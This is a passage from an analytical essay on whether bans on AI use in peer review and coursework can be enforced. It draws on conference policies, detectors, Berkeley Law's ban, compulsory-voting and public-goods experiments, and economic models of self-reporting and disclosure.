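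Several reviewers found the hidden instructions and objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, who wrote that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. He found the text when he converted a paper into a Word document. He at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction to manipulate reviewers, and withdrew his objection only when he found the same thing in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the papers, but other reviewers may have penalised papers without contacting them.

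Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews copied from a chatbot. He is defending his own method, but the support and the resentment can both be real. Researchers are both authors and reviewers, so the same person may want a trap for whoever reviews their paper and resent finding one in a paper they are reviewing.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the phrases. ICML's were random pairs that nobody would write by accident. The Transmitter's examples from NeurIPS include "The claims of the paper", which many honest reviewers might write. Unless the NeurIPS organisers required several phrases together, a match there would be much weaker evidence. They declined to discuss the details, saying that this would make the check less effective.

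### Detectors and the burden of proof

NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. Authors had to write these papers largely themselves, use AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes, and attest that they had done so. NeurIPS (2026) then ran 969 submissions through the AI detector Pangram. The organisers rejected 178 (18.4 percent), and another 123 faced rejection unless their authors showed that they had followed the rule.

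The organisers rejected only 77 of the 178 on the program's score alone. They rejected another 22, whose scores of 50 percent or more were not enough for rejection on their own, because the authors had said they used no AI or had said nothing about it.

To test Pangram, the organisers ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, all written before ChatGPT existed. It gave none of them a score of 50 percent or more. That is reassuring but compatible with an error rate of nearly 2 percent, which would mean about 18 innocent papers among the 969. Other audits that the organisers cite put the rate below 0.1 percent, or about one paper. The organisers also had an AI edit or rewrite passages from ten papers to different degrees. Pangram flagged passages that the AI had written, but none that the AI had changed in ways the policy allowed.

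Ten passages is a very small sample, and other evidence is less encouraging. Kim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Saha and others that tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often classified human-written reviews polished by AI as AI-generated. Even a low false positive rate would lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations across a whole conference.

A ban that allows AI polishing can be harder to enforce than a complete one, because a detector that flags polished text may accuse an innocent person. That error matters much less under a complete ban, where polishing is itself a breach. When they designed their policies, the ICML organisers noted that they could no longer rely on certain detectors once they allowed polishing.

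In doubtful cases, NeurIPS asked authors for a version history showing the paper before and after AI edited it. Authors who had kept drafts could clear themselves, but an honest author who had kept saving over a single file would have had trouble doing so. NeurIPS had not told authors in its rules to keep such a record.

### Berkeley's ban on AI in coursework

The law school at the University of California, Berkeley, had a 2023 policy that let students use AI for brainstorming and correcting grammar, but it later gave up this partial permission. Chris Hoofnagle, a professor who helped write the replacement, said the permission had become a "get out of jail free" card, in an interview that TaxProf Blog reprinted in *UC-Berkeley Law School Cracks Down on AI* (2026). Students accused of plagiarism replied that they had only used AI to correct their grammar, and that it had rewritten the paper.

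The school's new policy, announced in May 2026, covers all 1,120 students. Students may not use AI in any exam, or for "conceptualizing, outlining, drafting, revising, translating, or editing" anything they submit for credit. They may use it to find sources, prepare for class or tutor themselves. Teachers can depart from the policy in writing, but must then require students to disclose any AI use this allows.

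Hoofnagle doesn't claim the school can enforce all of this. LawNext's *In Banning AI, Is Berkeley Law Shortchanging Its Students* (2026) reports that he called policing AI a "Sisyphean task". The school "obviously can't ban search", but legal databases and search engines now put AI summaries above their ordinary results, so a student could break the rule on outlining by reading the top of a results page.

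The school has two better means of enforcement. It moved several take-home exams into supervised rooms, as Serrano did at Brown. It also treats a citation to a nonexistent case as presumptive evidence of forbidden AI use, and a teacher can check a citation in a minute. The policy is strict about AI use that neither measure catches, where a teacher has little evidence.

Critics of the ban mostly attack its purpose. Bob Ambrogi of LawNext accepts that first-year students should learn to read a case unaided. But he argues that graduates must also know how to catch an AI's mistakes, and that they should learn this where an error affects a grade and not a client's case. Tobin and Irwin, in *Do Law School AI Bans Teach The Wrong Lesson*, would let teachers set the rules for each assignment. They compare grammar correction to a pair of glasses and call the ban on it cruel to students with dyslexia,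 who would have to apply for an exemption. Seth Chandler, a law professor at Houston quoted by TaxProf Blog, thinks the policy's central terms are too ambiguous to apply.

Chandler's objection bears most directly on honesty. A student who isn't sure whether asking an AI to explain a doctrine counts as "conceptualizing" a paper can decide that it doesn't, much as some blood donors decided that the question didn't apply to them. Under the policy, students in doubt are supposed to ask their teacher and get the answer in writing. Scrupulous students will do that and may lose a day waiting, while others go ahead without asking.

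### How often students break the rules

Surveys show that most students use AI. The Dallas Express' *UC Berkeley Law Bans AI for Student Work* cites a 2026 Gallup study in which 57 percent of American college students used it for coursework at least weekly, and a British survey from the same year in which 94 percent of undergraduates used it to help with assessed work. But these figures include permitted use, since many of the students attend universities that allow some AI. The 94 percent, for example, would include a student who asked ChatGPT for reading suggestions with their teacher's permission.

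Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy. The rate at ICML was lower, at 22.5 percent, but those reviewers had agreed to the ban and could have chosen otherwise. Berkeley's students have no such choice and are competing for grades, so I expect their rate to be closer to the employees' than to the reviewers', though nobody has measured it.

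A detector would not settle whether a student used AI, because it would sometimes flag honest work. Suppose Berkeley's students each hand in ten pieces of work a year, 11,200 in all, and none of them uses AI. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest work would still lead to about 11 false accusations a year, and one that wrongly flags 1 percent would lead to about 112. Pangram's low error rates come from tests on academic papers, and its error rates on student essays may be higher or lower.

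### Rules about what can be checked

Some institutions have stopped trying to establish who used AI and instead regulate what they can see. arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers that journals have not yet reviewed, announced one such rule in May 2026. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that arXiv will ban authors for a year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an AI wrote. Examples include references to works that don't exist and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as an offer to make further changes. After the ban, arXiv will post an author's papers only if a respected journal or conference has accepted them.

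This rule still allows authors to use AI, so they have no reason to deny using it. The evidence is also in the paper itself, where anyone can see it. The rule's main strength is that an author who wants to avoid arXiv's ban has to check the references, which is what arXiv wants. The UCI's haematocrit limit lacked this strength, because a cyclist could satisfy it and still dope by staying just below 50 percent.

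The check covers only part of the problem, because a paper with perfect references can still have a worthless argument. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, pointed out that thousands of papers a year may contain invented references, and that staff would have to judge each case and hear appeals. He warned that if they act on only a few, authors will have little reason to change. This is the problem of a low p again, but here the cause is that arXiv might not have time to punish breaches it could prove.

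STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper for 2027 to have a video in which one of its authors explains the work. An author could have an AI write the paper and then study it until they could explain it, but then at least one author would understand the paper. An author could also read out an AI-written script, so the video is better evidence of understanding than a signature but not as good as a live conversation.

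ICLR, a third large machine-learning conference, has a rule closer to cycling's biological passport, which compares a person with their own earlier record instead of with a general standard. Reviewers who use AI to polish a review must also submit the unpolished version. ICLR will treat a large mismatch between the two as misrepresentation, and may reject the reviewer's own papers. The weakness is that reviewers must write the unpolished version without AI, but nobody watches them do it.

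### An anti-doping agency for education

Cycling's Festina scandal led to the creation of the World Anti-Doping Agency, and Akbari (2024) argued in *The AI Cheating Crisis* that education may need a similar body to define cheating with AI and set standards for preventing and detecting it. He had no faith in honor codes or in detectors, which he thought students could easily fool, and wanted supervisors at every exam, whether in person or online. The scandal could instead be taken as a reason to abandon bans that no test can enforce.

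Akbari cited a survey of 1,000 students in which 89 percent had used ChatGPT for homework and 48 percent for a test or quiz at home, yet 72 percent thought colleges should ban it from their networks. He argued that they weren't hypocrites, because when enough people can cheat at little risk, the others feel they have to. The doping models describe the same prisoner's dilemma, and the young rider who hoped a test for EPO would arrive before he had to start taking it was in much the same position. But the survey can't show how many students felt forced to use ChatGPT, and some of the homework may have allowed it.

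A common definition would help with one problem at both ICML and Berkeley, where people don't know which uses of AI are allowed. But it would be much harder to write than a list of banned drugs. EPO gives a cyclist the same kind of advantage in every race, whereas using AI to draft an argument defeats the purpose of a first-year writing exercise but may be exactly what a course on legal technology is meant to teach. Tobin and Irwin's proposal to set rules for each assignment suits these differences better than a central agency would.

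The comparison with cycling also supports Akbari less than he suggests. Customs officers found Festina's drugs, and surveys indicate that most athletes who dope still escape the agency's tests. Supervised exams are a stronger remedy than anything available to cycling, because an invigilator can watch a whole exam but a tester can't watch a rider all year. They don't help with a dissertation, which a student writes over months in private. They are also expensive, and Akbari worried that a part-time teacher with hundreds of students could not move every test into a classroom.

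## What an unenforced rule can still achieve

A teacher who can't supervise every piece of work could give up a ban on AI, or keep it and accept that most breaches will go unnoticed. Keeping it makes sense if enough people will obey a rule they could safely break. Some of the best evidence that people will obey such rules comes from places that made voting compulsory but barely punished non-voters.

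### Voting as a duty

Legal scholars use the term "expressive effect" for the influence a law has apart from its penalties. By declaring something a duty or a wrong, a law may change how people see it, or make them more willing to reproach anyone who ignores it. In *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, Funk (2004) looked for this effect in Switzerland. In 1951, five cantons (Swiss states) fined citizens for not voting, usually one franc, less than a dollar. Four of them later repealed the duty, at different times. Funk compared turnout in national parliamentary elections across all the cantons between 1951 and 1999, and estimated that repeal reduced turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points.

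Hardly anyone votes just to avoid a one-franc fine. Funk could also check whether small savings of effort affected turnout, because the cantons were introducing postal voting over the same period. Turnout did not rise significantly, even though people no longer had to go to the polls.

The effect varied widely between cantons, though. Turnout fell by 16 to 18 points in Aargau, while repeal had no detectable effect in Zurich. Zurich had raised its fine from one franc to ten, and Funk suggests that some citizens may have stopped feeling guilty about staying at home once they had to pay a real price for it. In St. Gallen, turnout had dropped sharply before the repeal, so lawmakers there may have abandoned a duty that citizens had already stopped taking seriously. Funk studied only four repeals and warned against drawing firm conclusions.

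Two other cantons provide evidence against a purely expressive effect. Ticino made voting a civic duty in 1920 without any penalty. Vaud did the same in 1924 but charged non-voters two francs, more than an hour's pay for a metalworker. Hangartner and Schmid (2010), in *The Participation Gap*, found that turnout rose in Vaud but not in Ticino. In later work, Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid put Vaud's gain at about 30 percentage points and found that it disappeared soon after the canton repealed the law. The tiny fines Funk studied may have worked partly because they reminded non-voters of their duty every year, whereas Ticino had no such reminder.

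Newer evidence is more favourable. The University of Georgia's *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout* describes a study of the Indian state of Karnataka, which made voting in local elections compulsory in 2015 with no penalties. Turnout in village elections rose by 6.5 to 14 percentage points. Shane Singh, who led that study, also compared countries and found that compulsory voting adds 8 to 10 points without sanctions and nearly 20 with them, according to the University of Georgia's *Enforcement key to mandatory voting*. The size of the penalty made no visible difference. An unenforced duty to vote therefore probably raises turnout in most places, by about half as much as an enforced one.

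Voting is an easy case, however, because it takes little time, officials can see who turned up, and a citizen who stays at home doesn't have to lie about it. Taxpayers have more to gain by disobeying. In *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) studied a local church tax in Germany that people were legally bound to pay but that the church had never enforced. They found that people's own motives produced a substantial amount of compliance, and that a sense of duty could explain a significant part of it. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, some taxpayers received letters stating that the church would not enforce the tax, so the researchers could rule out mistaken fear of punishment as the reason for paying.

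The closest evidence on AI use is ICML's randomised trial, in which the ban reduced AI-written reviews even though most offenders could get around it. Fear of being caught by the hidden phrases may explain part of the drop.

### Obligations in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effect of what a rule requires from the effect of the penalty behind it. In *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, Galbiati and Vertova (2007) gave 108 students at the University of Siena 20 tokens each and put them in groups of six. Students could keep their tokens or put them in a common pool. Each token in the pool returned 0.3 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.8 tokens in total but the giver got back only 0.3.

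One set of students had no required minimum contribution, while other sets were told to give at least 4 or at least 16 tokens. Students could still give less. Each had a one-in-twelve chance of being checked. A checked student lost 1.2 tokens for each token below the minimum and gained 1.2 for each token above it. On average, this added 0.1 tokens to the return on each token given. The total return was therefore 0.4 tokens, so a selfish student would have given nothing whatever the minimum.

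| Required minimum | Average gift | Gift expected from others | Average gift planned for given behaviour by others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.30 | 9.44 | 7.81 |
| 4 | 9.36 | 8.69 | 10.31 |
| 16 | 15.05 | 14.67 | 12.62 |

The high minimum nearly doubled what students gave, although it left their incentives unchanged. This was partly because they expected more from each other, but they also became more willing to give. For the last column, students stated how much they would give at every possible average gift by the others, from 0 to 20. With the high minimum, they planned to give almost five tokens more for the same average gift by the others. The low minimum had no significant effect on actual gifts, probably because most students were already giving more than that.

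The effect fades when people play repeatedly. Galbiati and Vertova (2008), in *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games*, found that an obligation alone could not keep contributions up over time, and that raising the minimum revived them only temporarily. Their *How laws affect behavior* (2014) reported that obligations still had a sizeable effect without penalties, but adding weak incentives sustained high contributions much better. A teacher who can make even occasional checks should therefore probably keep making them.

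Who makes the rule also matters. Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, ran a similar game with 102 students in groups of three, in which the rule was to contribute everything. Giving all 20 points left a student 10 points worse off, so a severe fine made obeying worthwhile but a mild fine of 4 points did not. When the experimenters imposed the mild fine, students contributed 38 percent of their points, compared with 30 percent with no rule, a difference that could be due to chance. When the groups voted on the mild fine, students contributed 64 percent in groups that approved it and 22 percent in groups that rejected it.

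The students who voted against the rule gave just as much when it passed, which suggests that the result wasn't simply due to more cooperative people voting for it. Students' expectations of each other changed with the votes. They expected the other two to contribute about a quarter of their points if neither had voted for the rule, and about 95 percent if both had. This may help explain why a fair number of ICML's reviewers kept to a ban that most of them had agreed to. In Ticino, however, citizens approved the voting duty in a referendum and turnout still didn't rise.

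### Acting on the cases that surface

A rule can be useful even if it deters few people, because it gives an authority grounds to act when evidence turns up. USADA could punish Lance Armstrong on his former teammates' testimony because EPO was against the rules, whereas the American cyclists who had transfusions before the 1984 Olympics kept their medals because transfusions were not yet banned. Evidence can surface years later, as it did with stored urine samples, so dropping a ban because nobody can detect a breach today also means giving up any cases that later tests might prove.

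The drawback of a rarely enforced rule is that an authority can choose whom to punish. The legal scholar W. Robert Thomas cites the American government's investigation of Ferguson, Missouri, which found that police enforced jaywalking rules disproportionately against Black residents. When most people break a rule, the few who are punished may be those someone already disliked or suspected. A teacher who can't check everyone's essays may look hardest at students who have never written well before.

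A rule might also help honest people refuse pressure from others. The coach Sandro Donati backed his runners when they refused blood transfusions, which sport then allowed. A ban would have given athletes with less principled coaches a reason to refuse too. In the payoff model, g, the gain from breaking the rule, includes pleasing a coach or a boss, and a good excuse for refusing makes that part smaller.

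This argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and professional cycling in the 1990s counts against it. Team doctors were handing out EPO after the sport had already banned it. An excuse helps only if the person applying the pressure cares about the rule or fears being reported.

### Is every law unenforceable?

Critics called Berkeley law school's near-total ban on AI unrealistic and unenforceable. Adam Kotsko, in *Every law is unenforceable*, replied in 2026 that the same is true of "literally every law, ever". Murders and robberies happen every day, and no police force can stop every drunk driver from getting into a car, yet nobody proposes to legalise these crimes. He bans AI in his own courses, even for brainstorming, and is sure he has missed papers that used it. In his view, critics of such bans expect complete success, which is impossible.

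He is right about that standard. Thomas similarly argues that enforcing every law as fully as possible would waste money and require oppressive surveillance. Enforcement can also be far from complete in the worked example, where catching one breach in twenty from the start kept honest people in the lax group.

But the comparison with drunk driving leaves out the difference between a low chance of detection and almost none. If police caught drunk drivers on one trip in a hundred, someone who drove drunk every week would have about a 40 percent chance of getting caught within a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). A student who asks a chatbot for essay ideas at home and then writes the essay unaided has almost no chance of getting caught, however often they do it. Murder usually leaves a body, and drunk driving can lead to a crash or a failed breath test, but brainstorming may leave nothing that a teacher could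 find.

Kotsko's other argument doesn't depend on detection. A ban forces students to hide their AI use and stops them from discussing it as if it were normal, which may make them feel ashamed. He welcomes this because he thinks cheating is wrong and students should feel bad about it. Critics of unenforceable rules consider this concealment the main harm. Both could be right about different students, since shame may stop some from using AI while others use it anyway and learn to lie.

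But shame only works if students have to hide their AI use from people whose opinion they care about. Professional cyclists hid their doping from outsiders but not from each other, and it came to seem normal. Students who deceive their teachers but swap prompts with their friends may also feel little shame.

### Two teachers who can't check

Lizzie, an academic at the University of British Columbia, discovered hours before a doctoral examination she was due to chair that the student had written part of the thesis with AI. The preface mentioned this in a single sentence, and an outside examiner had flagged whole paragraphs. In response, she announced in *I am no longer chairing defenses or joining committees*, a guest post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that she would chair an examination only if the student stated that they had not used generative AI in writing the thesis. Students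 who want her on their supervisory committee may use AI to correct grammar, but they must first write a short document with examples of acceptable editing and of editing that would count as plagiarism, and they must keep a record of the changes.

She admits that, as with older kinds of plagiarism, she "can never know" whether students follow the rules. But she can make clear that breaking them is misconduct and leave the decision to the student. One reader predicted that rules like hers would lead students to lie if other academics adopted them. She replied that she wasn't sure how much the possibility of lying should determine her rules, and that she still hoped for honesty.

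Her approach probably makes students more reluctant to lie than a clause in a university handbook would. Students make the promise to a particular person, who has explained that she doesn't want to spend her limited time editing a machine's prose. The document with examples also makes it harder for students to tell themselves they misunderstood the rule, as some blood donors and peer reviewers could.

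Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, relies more on persuasion. *How to Justify an AI Ban in Your Classroom* (Lin, 2025) describes an essay of more than 12,000 words that he gives his students to explain why he bans AI. He argues, for example, that if AI takes over most work, people whose only skill is using it will be easy to replace and badly paid. He chose a complete ban because he thought permitting some uses would send mixed messages. He uses quizzes, an assignment and a running online discussion to get students to read the essay.

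Lin hopes that students who accept his reasons will make the ban "self-enforcing", but he still has penalties for those who don't. His argument about jobs is meant to lower g by persuading students that they gain less from AI than they think. It should work best on students who want to learn the subject. A student who only needs the grade, or who has three deadlines that week, gains as much from a chatbot as before. Another philosopher, Eddy Nahmias, commented that he would have his students debate whether they should be allowed to use AI before he gave his reasons. Tyran and Feld's results suggest that involving students might help, particularly if they hear each other support the rule. Neither Lin nor Lizzie reports how many students complied.

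### When conscience isn't enough

In the payoff model, a sense of duty deters rule-breaking in the same way as a higher L. If persuasion adds 5 to everyone's lying cost in the lax group, or takes 5 off the gain, the share who break the rule falls from 85 to 60 percent. Honest people then get 32, slightly more than the 30 they could get elsewhere, so they stay. Persuasion can therefore have as much effect as catching several more cheats in every hundred.

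Persuasion works much less well when the gain from breaking the rule is larger. If the gain rises from 20 to 30, everyone in the lax group still breaks the rule after the same persuasion. To keep honest people from leaving, persuasion would have to add nearly 14 to everybody's lying cost, instead of nearly 4. Persuasion also works less well when competition is fiercer. If honest people lose up to 40 instead of 30 to cheating rivals, they leave once half the group cheats, so reducing the share of cheaters to 60 percent no longer keeps them.

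Weisberg (2003), in *Norms and Criminal Law, and the Norms of Criminal Law Scholarship*, doubted that appeals to social norms could do much about crime, except for minor offences by "otherwise socially sensitive individuals". Most students who use AI against the rules probably fit that description, so his objection is weaker here than for violent crime. But the least scrupulous people are also the least likely to respond to persuasion, and in a contest where a few winners take most of the reward, a handful of them can beat everyone else.

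Persuasion can also fail if it comes too late. Once the lax group has collapsed to 35 people who all cheat, adding 5 to their lying costs makes all but 10 of them leave, and no honest person returns. A mistaken belief that most others cheat can do the same damage, because people decide whether to stay based on what they think their rivals are doing.

One reader of Lizzie's post, who works at a university, said that a department there prohibited generative AI and "nobody cared" until five of the eight students in a seminar failed for using it. Their papers contained invented sources and misattributed statements. The department is now writing guidelines on how students may use AI.

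## When people will disclose: the incentives

A department that starts allowing AI will probably also want students to say how they used it. Whether they do depends on how the consequences of admitting it compare with those of keeping quiet.

### The disclosure condition

A disclosure rule adds a choice to the payoff model, which is to use the drug or the chatbot and admit it. Someone who does this gets V + g − b × s − D, where D, the disclosure cost, covers everything they lose by admitting it, such as marks, money or trust. They have nothing to hide, no lie to tell and no penalty to fear. Someone who hides the same conduct gets V + g − b × s − p × F − k − L. Most of the terms are the same, so a user will disclose if

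D ≤ p × F + k + L.

They must also prefer open use to abstaining, which they do if D is less than g.

In the lax group, lying costs are spread evenly from 0 to 20, the expected penalty is 1, and hiding costs 2. Each person gains 20 from use, and hidden use costs them 3 plus their own lying cost. The table shows what 100 people in this group choose at first, and how many remain after those with better alternatives leave.

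| Disclosure cost (D) | Use and disclose | Use and hide | Abstain | Remain in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| 15 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 35 |
| 25 | 0 | 85 | 15 | 35 |

At D = 2, even a person with no conscience is better off admitting use, so everyone uses and discloses. At D = 8, the 25 people whose lying cost is below 5 are better off hiding their use. The other 75 disclose and get 32, slightly more than the 30 they could get by leaving.

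At D = 15, 40 people would still rather disclose than hide, but they end up with only 25, so they leave. The 25 hiders with the highest lying costs also leave, and the 35 who remain are the same people who remained under the ban. At D = 25, disclosing is worse than abstaining, so nobody discloses, 85 people hide, and the field again shrinks to 35. A ban is therefore the extreme case of a disclosure rule, in which D is so high that nobody discloses. In this example, any disclosure rule with D above 10 has the same final result as a ban.

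Better detection makes people more truthful at any D. If the organisers catch 5 percent of those who hide instead of 1 percent, only five people hide at D = 8. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring*, a 2019 paper, makes the related general point that a scheme that invites people to report themselves can improve on one that doesn't, even if some of them lie, because the authority can punish the lies it detects.

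### What disclosure does not cure

As under open permission, people have to use the drug to keep up. When D is 2, everyone in the lax group gets 38, compared with 50 if nobody used it, and anyone who abstains alone gets 20.

Now suppose the drug harms its users, and one person would give up 10 to avoid that harm. Using it openly is worth 28 to them, abstaining is worth 20, and leaving is worth 30, so they leave. In the scrupulous group, whose lying costs run from 0 to 40, the same person could have abstained under the ban and received 37.25.

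Disclosure also removes conscience as a reason to abstain. Under the ban, 57.5 percent of the scrupulous group abstained because using the drug would have meant lying about it. At D = 2 they can use it without lying, and all of them do. Their own payoff rises slightly, from 37.25 to 38, but the group's average payoff falls from about 40.9 to 38 because many more people are now gaining at each other's expense. In the lax group, where the ban fails and 65 people end up leaving, disclosure raises the average from about 31.2 to 38.

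These comparisons assume that use harms rivals more (30) than it helps the user (20). If the harm to rivals, b, were 10, as it might be for a tool that mostly helps people do better work, everyone would get 58 under disclosure, more than the 50 they would get if nobody used the tool.

Organisers might try to cancel the advantage by marking down anyone who admits to it. To cancel all of it, they would have to set D at 20, and 85 people in the lax group would then hide. Getting the truth from someone with no conscience would take an expected penalty of 18, the same penalty needed to enforce the ban. Blood services face the same problem when they turn away donors who admit to a risk.

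Disclosure therefore suits conduct that does harm mainly by deceiving people. If a viewer wants to know whether a photograph is real, an honest label is enough. But if a teacher sets an essay so that students will practise writing, a student who admits that a chatbot wrote it still hasn't had the practice. And an author who doesn't want anyone to give their unpublished paper to a chatbot is hardly better off for learning that a reviewer did.

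### A smaller penalty for owning up

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) is the standard economic analysis of rewarding people who admit offences. It adds self-reporting to Becker's model of crime. An offender can report the offence and pay a fixed sanction, or keep quiet and risk a larger one. Kaplow and Shavell set the sanction for reporting equal to the expected penalty for keeping quiet, or slightly below it.

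Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 factories, 300 of which spill chemicals. It inspects one factory in ten, at $1,000 an inspection, and fines any it catches $50,000, so the expected fine for a spill is $5,000. If the regulator instead lets a factory report its own spill, pay $5,000 and skip inspection, the average cost of spilling stays the same, and so does the number of spills. But the regulator now has to inspect only one in ten of the 700 factories that don't report a spill, so it spends $70,000 instead of $100,000. Owners who report also replace a one-in-ten chance of losing $50,000 with a certain bill of $5,000, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk.

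In this scheme every guilty factory reports itself, so inspectors never catch one. They still have to inspect, or the factories would stop reporting. If the inspectors sometimes make mistakes, every factory they punish is innocent. This should worry a conference that combines a disclosure rule with an AI detector, although in practice some guilty people would also keep quiet, so not everyone caught would be innocent.

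People can also admit to a small offence to hide a larger one, as a student might admit to using AI for grammar when it drafted the essay. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to check people less often the more they admit. Suppose the sanction is 10 for admitting to AI drafting and 2 for admitting to grammar help, and the most anyone can lose is 100. By their formula, the teacher should check 10 percent of students who admit nothing, about 8 percent of those who admit to grammar help, and none who admit to drafting. A student who drafted with AI but admits only to grammar help then loses 2 and has an 8 percent chance of losing another 98. The expected loss is about 10, the same as for admitting to drafting.

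The scheme depends heavily on p. In the earlier example of a university that catches one cheat in a thousand, the expected penalty is only $40. A student who has no conscience and finds hiding effortless will admit to using ChatGPT only if admission costs them $40 or less, and a lower grade could easily cost more. When p is close to zero, the charge for disclosure must be too. If p is zero, there can be no charge, and the rule amounts to permission to use ChatGPT with a request to mention it.

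With such a small charge, the scheme deters no more people than the unenforced penalty did. Kaplow and Shavell don't count this as a loss, because self-reporting doesn't change behaviour in their model. But the offenders in that model have no aversion to lying. A ban deters people who dislike lying even if p is zero, and letting them admit the conduct for a small charge removes that deterrent.

The rule-maker can penalise disclosure a little more heavily when hiding an offence takes effort. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, pointed out that people who report themselves no longer put effort into avoiding detection, so the government can sometimes deter offences with less enforcement. In the payoff model, someone with no conscience will accept a loss of up to 3 to disclose, instead of 1, because disclosing also saves them the 2 they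 would have lost by hiding. The saving can be much larger in practice, as it would have been for cyclists who hid their transfusions.

People also differ in how likely they are to get caught. In *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, Innes (2000) found that in that case, only offenders who run a high enough risk of being caught report themselves under the best scheme. With D at 8, a person with no conscience discloses only if their chance of detection is at least 6 percent. A reviewer who pastes in a chatbot's answer may face that risk, while one who rewords it probably doesn't. The people who stay silent will then include those best at hiding what they did.

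### Costs that the rule-maker does not set

A university can promise not to penalise students who disclose, but it can't promise that nobody will think less of them, as happened to cyclists who confessed to doping. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* models a content platform whose viewers value work less once it carries an AI label, and penalise creators further if the platform catches them hiding their use of AI. In this model, the disclosure rule leaves creators as a group worse off, even where it raises the platform's profit.

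In that model, the rule is best for the platform only when AI is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of money. If AI is poor, the rule mostly discourages people from using it and doesn't improve the content. If AI is very good, the viewers' discount discourages creators from using a tool that would have improved their work. As AI improves, the platform does best to move from strict enforcement to partial checks, and then to no enforcement.

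The size of D in practice depends on who reads the statement and what it admits. Machine-learning conferences now require authors to say how they used AI, and some of the readers will be AI systems. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) took 150 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, changed only the section on AI use and compared the ratings that AI reviewers gave them. Admitting that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference. There was some evidence of lower ratings when the statement credited an AI agent with the research or named an AI as the author.

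The experiment was preliminary, used one statement for each level of use, and tested AI reviewers, though the paper cites evidence that people have less trust in those who disclose AI use. Still, if D rises with the amount of AI use, a disclosure rule will work better for minor uses than for the ones readers most want to know about.

### Keeping quiet and saying something false

L is the hardest of these terms to measure, but a laboratory experiment gives some idea of it when admission costs money. In *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, Friesen and Gangadharan (2012) had 115 people, mostly students, make production decisions that could cause an "accident". Reporting an accident meant a fine of 12 Australian dollars, while hiding one carried a 50 percent chance of an inspection and a $15 fine, an expected cost of $7.50.

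Participants reported only 15 percent of their accidents. Almost half the participants never reported one, and only 4 percent always did. In the example's lax group at D = 8, by contrast, 75 percent disclose, although admitting leaves them 5 worse off than hiding would, counting the expected penalty and the effort of hiding. The units differ, so the experiment doesn't refute the example, but it suggests the example may overstate people's aversion to lying.

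The same people were more honest in another task, in which they solved puzzles and paid themselves from an envelope of coins. Two-thirds took no more than they had earned, although they had no reason to fear detection. People may find it harder to take money that isn't theirs than to conceal something that would get them fined. If so, L depends partly on the purpose of the lie.

Friesen and Gangadharan also varied how people reported accidents. People who could choose whether to report an accident reported 10 percent of them, while those who had to file a statement after every accident, saying whether they had had one, reported 20 percent. The incentives were identical, so the difference probably came from reluctance to tell an outright lie. The effect was clear only among people who had taken too much money in the puzzle task. They reported 5 percent of accidents when reporting was voluntary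 and 18 percent when it was compulsory.

A form that requires an answer should therefore get more disclosure than a box that people may leave blank. But it also leads people who would have stayed silent to lie. In the experiment, compulsory statements doubled the number of honest reports, to 20 percent of accidents, and the other 80 percent produced a false statement. Critics who object to unenforceable rules because they make people lie might well prefer the optional box.

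The experiment also suggests that being able to report accidents may make people less careful. When participants could report accidents, they chose the option that was certain to cause one in 33 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent when they couldn't. The rounds with reporting always came later, though, so practice or boredom could explain the change.

*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) separates two costs that L combines. A lying cost grows as a statement departs from what the agreed language requires, while a deception cost grows as the listener's belief departs from what the speaker thinks is true. A cyclist who said "I have never tested positive" to hide his doping incurred only the deception cost. In the model, heavier penalties for literal untruths make people exaggerate less, but they also transmit more of the language's imprecision to listeners. If a form asks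 about "AI assistance" and wrong answers are punished severely, cautious students might tick yes because they used a spellchecker, and the teacher would learn very little from their answers.

### Why a denial proves nothing

In some markets people disclose without any rule, because others assume the worst about anyone who keeps quiet. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can't see inside, but the seller knows the number and can't lie about it. If the label gives no number, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If it says "at least six", they should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. So the seller does best by printing the true number.

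Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

Both results depend on claims that a buyer can check. Grossman considers claims that anyone can verify after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond, and Milgrom notes that in his model the buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In Akerlof's market, by contrast, the owner of a good car can't prove that it is good. "I did not use AI" is like the claim of Akerlof's seller, because a student who used AI can write the same words and a teacher can't tell the difference.

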